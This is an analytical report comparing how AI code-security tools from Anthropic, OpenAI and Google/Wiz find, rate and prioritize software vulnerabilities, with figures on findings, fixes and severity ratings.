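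Anthropic was also slow to update the ledger. In July, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that Anthropic hadn't added anything since May, although more than 150 findings had passed their deadlines. Garrity counted 126 Glasswing findings with published CVEs, and attackers were known to have exploited one of them. That flaw, in the publishing platform Ghost, let strangers read the database without logging in. Anthropic lists it as critical, so the severity label was right in the one known case of exploitation. The low number of exploited flaws is otherwise hard to interpret, since a successful repair programme would also leave few flaws to exploit.

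Anthropic updated the ledger in late August, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through the result. The total had grown to 26,153 findings, and only 2,736 of them (10.5%) were in the ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Findings | Share of all 26,153 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, no confirmed fix | 2,096 | 8.0% |
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 0.9% |
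| Not yet reported | 191 | 0.7% |
| Duplicate | 2 | 0.01% |

Garrity put the share that had reached maintainers at 9.8%. This figure seems to include the withdrawn findings. The share is 8.8% without them and the duplicates.

He also thought that having more withdrawn findings than fixed ones cast doubt on Anthropic's true-positive rate, then 91.4%. That argument is weak because Anthropic withdraws an entry when the finding duplicates a known problem or when an edit to the details produces a new fingerprint. A finding may also remain unfixed only because the maintainer is busy.

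His comparison of severity ratings is much more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers must have lowered at least 44% of Claude's high and critical ratings, compared with the 31% that reviewers had lowered by May. Maintainers may have reason to play down flaws in their own software, but they know best which parts of it an attacker can reach.

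Nine in ten of the reported findings were labeled high or critical, so those labels do little to sort them. But Anthropic prioritizes reporting such findings, so the reported group was bound to contain many. Across all the findings in May, only 27% had those labels.

Garrity also found problems in Anthropic's records. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings while its ledger showed 202, and maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates. Removing duplicates is a basic part of triage, and these duplicates are probably the best evidence in the Glasswing data that Anthropic has made unnecessary work for the people receiving its reports.

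### How Claude Security sorts its findings

Glasswing's open-source scans are a public programme whose findings go to volunteers. A company that buys Claude Security gets findings about its own code, in a different form.

Claude Security was already in public beta on 30 April, four weeks before deSouza's post. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), Claude checked each finding in several stages before reporting it with a severity rating, a confidence rating, the likely impact and instructions for reproducing it. On its *Claude Security* page, Anthropic promises customers "a short, ranked list instead of a noisy report", which addresses much the same problem Google raised.

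Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Security* tells teams to begin with the most severe findings and work down. It also warns that regular scans need a named owner, because findings otherwise pile up into a backlog that people avoid. So Anthropic expects that even a sorted list can grow faster than a team works through it.

The ranking improved in October, when Anthropic started rating each finding against a **threat model**, a short description of what a system does, who can reach it and what it trusts. Claude drafts it from the code, and the customer can correct it. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* reserves the critical rating for flaws that let an attacker both read and change data over the network without a login, a victim's help or special conditions. If the attacker needs a login or can only read data, the rating is at most high.

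The online shop's photo-library flaw would be critical under these rules. The login-page flaw would be high, because strangers can read every customer's orders but can't change them. A team using Google's factors would rank the two flaws in the same order.

In Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026), Nathan Hunstad, a security director at the compliance company Vanta, said that after his team wrote its own risk policy into the threat model, with a focus on what outsiders can reach, the findings "matched how we prioritize instead of only a severity score". Hunstad was providing a testimonial for the product, but his remark also partly supports Google's criticism, because the team was getting little more than a severity score until it added its own policy.

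Anthropic says Claude tries to disprove its own findings, and the version in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, uses separate verifier agents for this. A second check by the same model should catch careless errors, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time, such as the false database finding that appeared in all 25 runs in Snyk's test.

### How Codex Security ranks and tests findings

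Codex Security has been part of Daybreak since the programme launched in May. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths* described a system that builds threat models, analyses attack paths and tests likely flaws in isolation, so that teams can focus on the exploitable ones. This description was public before Google complained about unprioritized lists.

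According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, Codex Security makes a temporary copy of the repository in an isolated container and writes a threat model. It then searches the code and its change history for likely flaws, ranks them, and tries to reproduce them in the container. Finally, it proposes patches for a person to review.

The threat model can be very short. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* gives an example for a public service that lets users change account details, accepts file uploads and writes billing changes to an internal system. The example ends with an instruction to focus on login checks and the code that reads uploaded files. The online shop could write something similar about its returns page, which could lead Codex Security to examine the photo library more closely.

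OpenAI says the tool uses the threat model to sort findings by their expected impact on the customer's system. If a customer changes the importance of a finding, Codex Security can update the threat model and use it in later scans. Google Cloud recommends roughly the same tuning to its own customers.

A finding gets a "validated" mark when a test succeeds. If the test fails, the finding stays on the list as unvalidated, with a log of what the tool tried, so that an engineer can try again. This is safer than the Mandiant guide's rule of discarding a finding after a failed test, but it leaves more for people to read.

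OpenAI has published several figures as evidence that its lists are clean:

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Noise down 84% | Repeated scans of the same repositories over time, in one case | How typical the case was, and how much noise was left |
| Overrated severity down more than 90% | The rate of such findings, compared with earlier in the private beta | The rate before and after |
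| False positives down more than 50% | The rate across all repositories, compared with earlier in the beta | The rate before and after |
| Critical findings in under 0.1% of commits | 792 critical findings in 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) over 30 days | How many of the 792 were real, and what the tool missed |

The first three figures compare Codex Security with an earlier version of itself. The claim about false positives would hold if the rate fell from 80% to 39% or from 10% to 4%, but those would be very different products. Without a starting rate, readers can't compare the improvement in severity ratings with Claude's 31%.

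The fourth figure measures volume. Most commits are small, so few should contain critical flaws, however accurate the tool is. Adding the 10,561 high-severity findings to the critical ones gives about one serious finding per 106 commits, and a busy company could make that many commits quickly.

Anthropic's numbers look worse than OpenAI's but are more useful to a buyer, because they give the share of findings that people checked and rejected, and outside firms did most of the checking. OpenAI's figures come from OpenAI alone.

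### Long lists, but sorted ones

The criticism holds up on volume. By June, Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). People had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had classified over 500,000 as fixed. That is an average of about 17 automatically closed findings per codebase, not counting findings still open. Some of the automatically closed findings may have disappeared only because developers deleted the code.

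OpenAI now largely agrees with Google, writing in the same announcement that the number of vulnerabilities found is overwhelming defenders and that patching has become the bottleneck. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* cites a July survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders by the company Echo. In it, 37% said that detecting more vulnerabilities than they could fix was their biggest barrier to securing the software they depend on. The reported result isn't broken down by tool, so it supports a complaint about scanning in general but doesn't show that either lab's product is worse than Google's.

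The word "unprioritized" was wrong for both products when deSouza used it, because both already ranked vulnerabilities for customers. A critic could fairly call those rankings crude or point out how often Claude overrates severity.

DeSouza's description may better fit companies that buy access to a model and build their own scanner around it, as the early Glasswing partners had to. If a user asks only for bugs, a model on its own may return an unsorted list of them. CrowdStrike's weekend of preparation shows how much work this left to the customer. In its May update, Anthropic began offering qualifying security teams some of the missing software, including a tool that triages findings and one that builds threat models. Google would face the same problem if it sold Gemini to security teams without Wiz or CodeMender.

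### What a code repository cannot show

A code repository doesn't show the live network, accounts and data that Wiz maps, which is a better argument for Google than the one in its launch post.

Part of this difference is easy to miss because OpenAI and Wiz use the word "reachable" differently. When OpenAI says that Codex Security checks whether flawed code is reachable, it means that an attacker's data could pass through the program to the flawed line. Wiz usually means that an attacker can connect to the machine. A finding can pass either test and fail the other. For example, the shop's warehouse program may pass every uploaded file straight to the photo library, even though no stranger can send it a file.

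As of late 2026, the tools appear to have access to the following:

| Information | Claude Security | Codex Security | Wiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Up to eight repositories per project | Connected repositories and their history | Repositories, plus findings from other scanners |
| Path from an input to the flaw | Traces it in the code | Traces it and tries to reproduce the attack | Triage agent reads the surrounding code |
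| Whether the internet can reach the machine | What the code or the team's notes reveal | What the code or the team's notes reveal | Reads network rules and tests from outside |
| Permissions now in force | What the code or the team's notes reveal | What the code or the team's notes reveal | Maps accounts and roles |
| Location of sensitive data | What the code or the team's notes reveal | What the code or the team's notes reveal | Maps data stores |
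| Simulated attacks | Not part of the documented process | In a container or an environment the customer sets up | On the live system |

The repeated entries in the middle columns are less serious than they look. Many companies keep files in their repositories that describe their servers, firewalls and permissions, and a model can read those files. Customers can also add documents. Anthropic tells teams to record how their code is deployed, who can reach it and which risks they have accepted, and it admits that a threat model written from code alone can miss these details.

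Code alone can reveal quite a lot about exposure. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports on an Anthropic study in which Claude searched 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, outsiders could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether the feature was switched on. The maintainers' fix helped make about a fifth of the code unreachable without a login. A repair like this protects against flaws nobody has found yet, which is the idea behind Google's prepare stage. But Claude examined default settings, which a particular company may have changed.

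Notes and configuration files also go out of date. Suppose the shop builds the software for its public server and its warehouse server from one repository. Claude Security would probably report the photo-library flaw once and rate it critical. The tool can take into account a note from the team that the warehouse server has no internet connection. But if a contractor later opens the firewall, the note becomes false and nothing in the repository changes. Wiz, however, should detect the new firewall rule.

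Claude Security also doesn't cover other companies' commercial software. Anthropic restricts it to code that the customer owns and has the right to scan, including open-source code in the customer's codebase. If the shop bought its reporting software from a vendor, the flaw there would be missing from the list. A company needs another tool for the commercial products it runs, which often include the firewalls and remote-access systems that attackers like most.

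Codex Security is a little more flexible here because it can start from someone else's report. According to OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, a team can give it security advisories, alerts from other scanners, bug-bounty reports or tickets. It checks each claim against the current code and explains whether the issue needs action, can be ruled out or needs more review. This can shorten an existing list without a new scan. It still works from the repository, so it can rule out a flawed library that the shop's code never calls, but it can't determine whether the shop's firewall blocks the attack.

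OpenAI may be moving in Wiz's direction. Its *Daybreak* page now describes a loop that runs from "inventory" through discovery and validation to repair. So far, the inventory in OpenAI's instructions for scanning many codebases is a list of repositories, which is much less than a map of live machines and permissions. OpenAI also says in its FAQ that Codex Security doesn't replace exploitability checks or human threat assessment.

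### Using the tools together

A company can use both approaches together, because Wiz can add its context to findings from outside scanners, including Mythos. Claude Security sends findings through an API, and both Codex Security and the Claude Code version of Claude Security can write them in SARIF, a standard format for scanner results.

The shop could therefore use Claude Security to find the login-page error, Wiz to confirm that the page is public and connected to the order database, and the Red Agent to try the attack. For the photo library, Wiz could split one finding into two and give the public server priority.

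Wiz's map can correct a wrong assumption about exposure, but it can't easily fix a rating when an error in a model's code analysis makes a harmless bug look critical. A company that runs Claude Security, Codex Security and CodeMender on the same code will also import many flaws three times.

It will pay three times as well. In *OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*, Forrester expects Daybreak to add to existing security budgets without replacing much. Its analysts think established security products will continue to hold the official record of vulnerabilities and manage the repairs, while the labs supply models. This is close to Montenegro and Ashley's view, and it supports a modest version of Google's pitch, that the labs' tools need something like Wiz beside them.

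The companies already work together. Anthropic named Wiz in April as one of the security firms building Claude Opus 4.7 into their products, and OpenAI included Wiz among its Daybreak partners in June. Google was a Glasswing partner from the start, so it had access to Mythos for seven weeks before it criticized other model providers in its launch post. According to the Atlantic Council, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed in March to a $12.5 million fund to help open-source maintainers triage and repair the large number of reported flaws.
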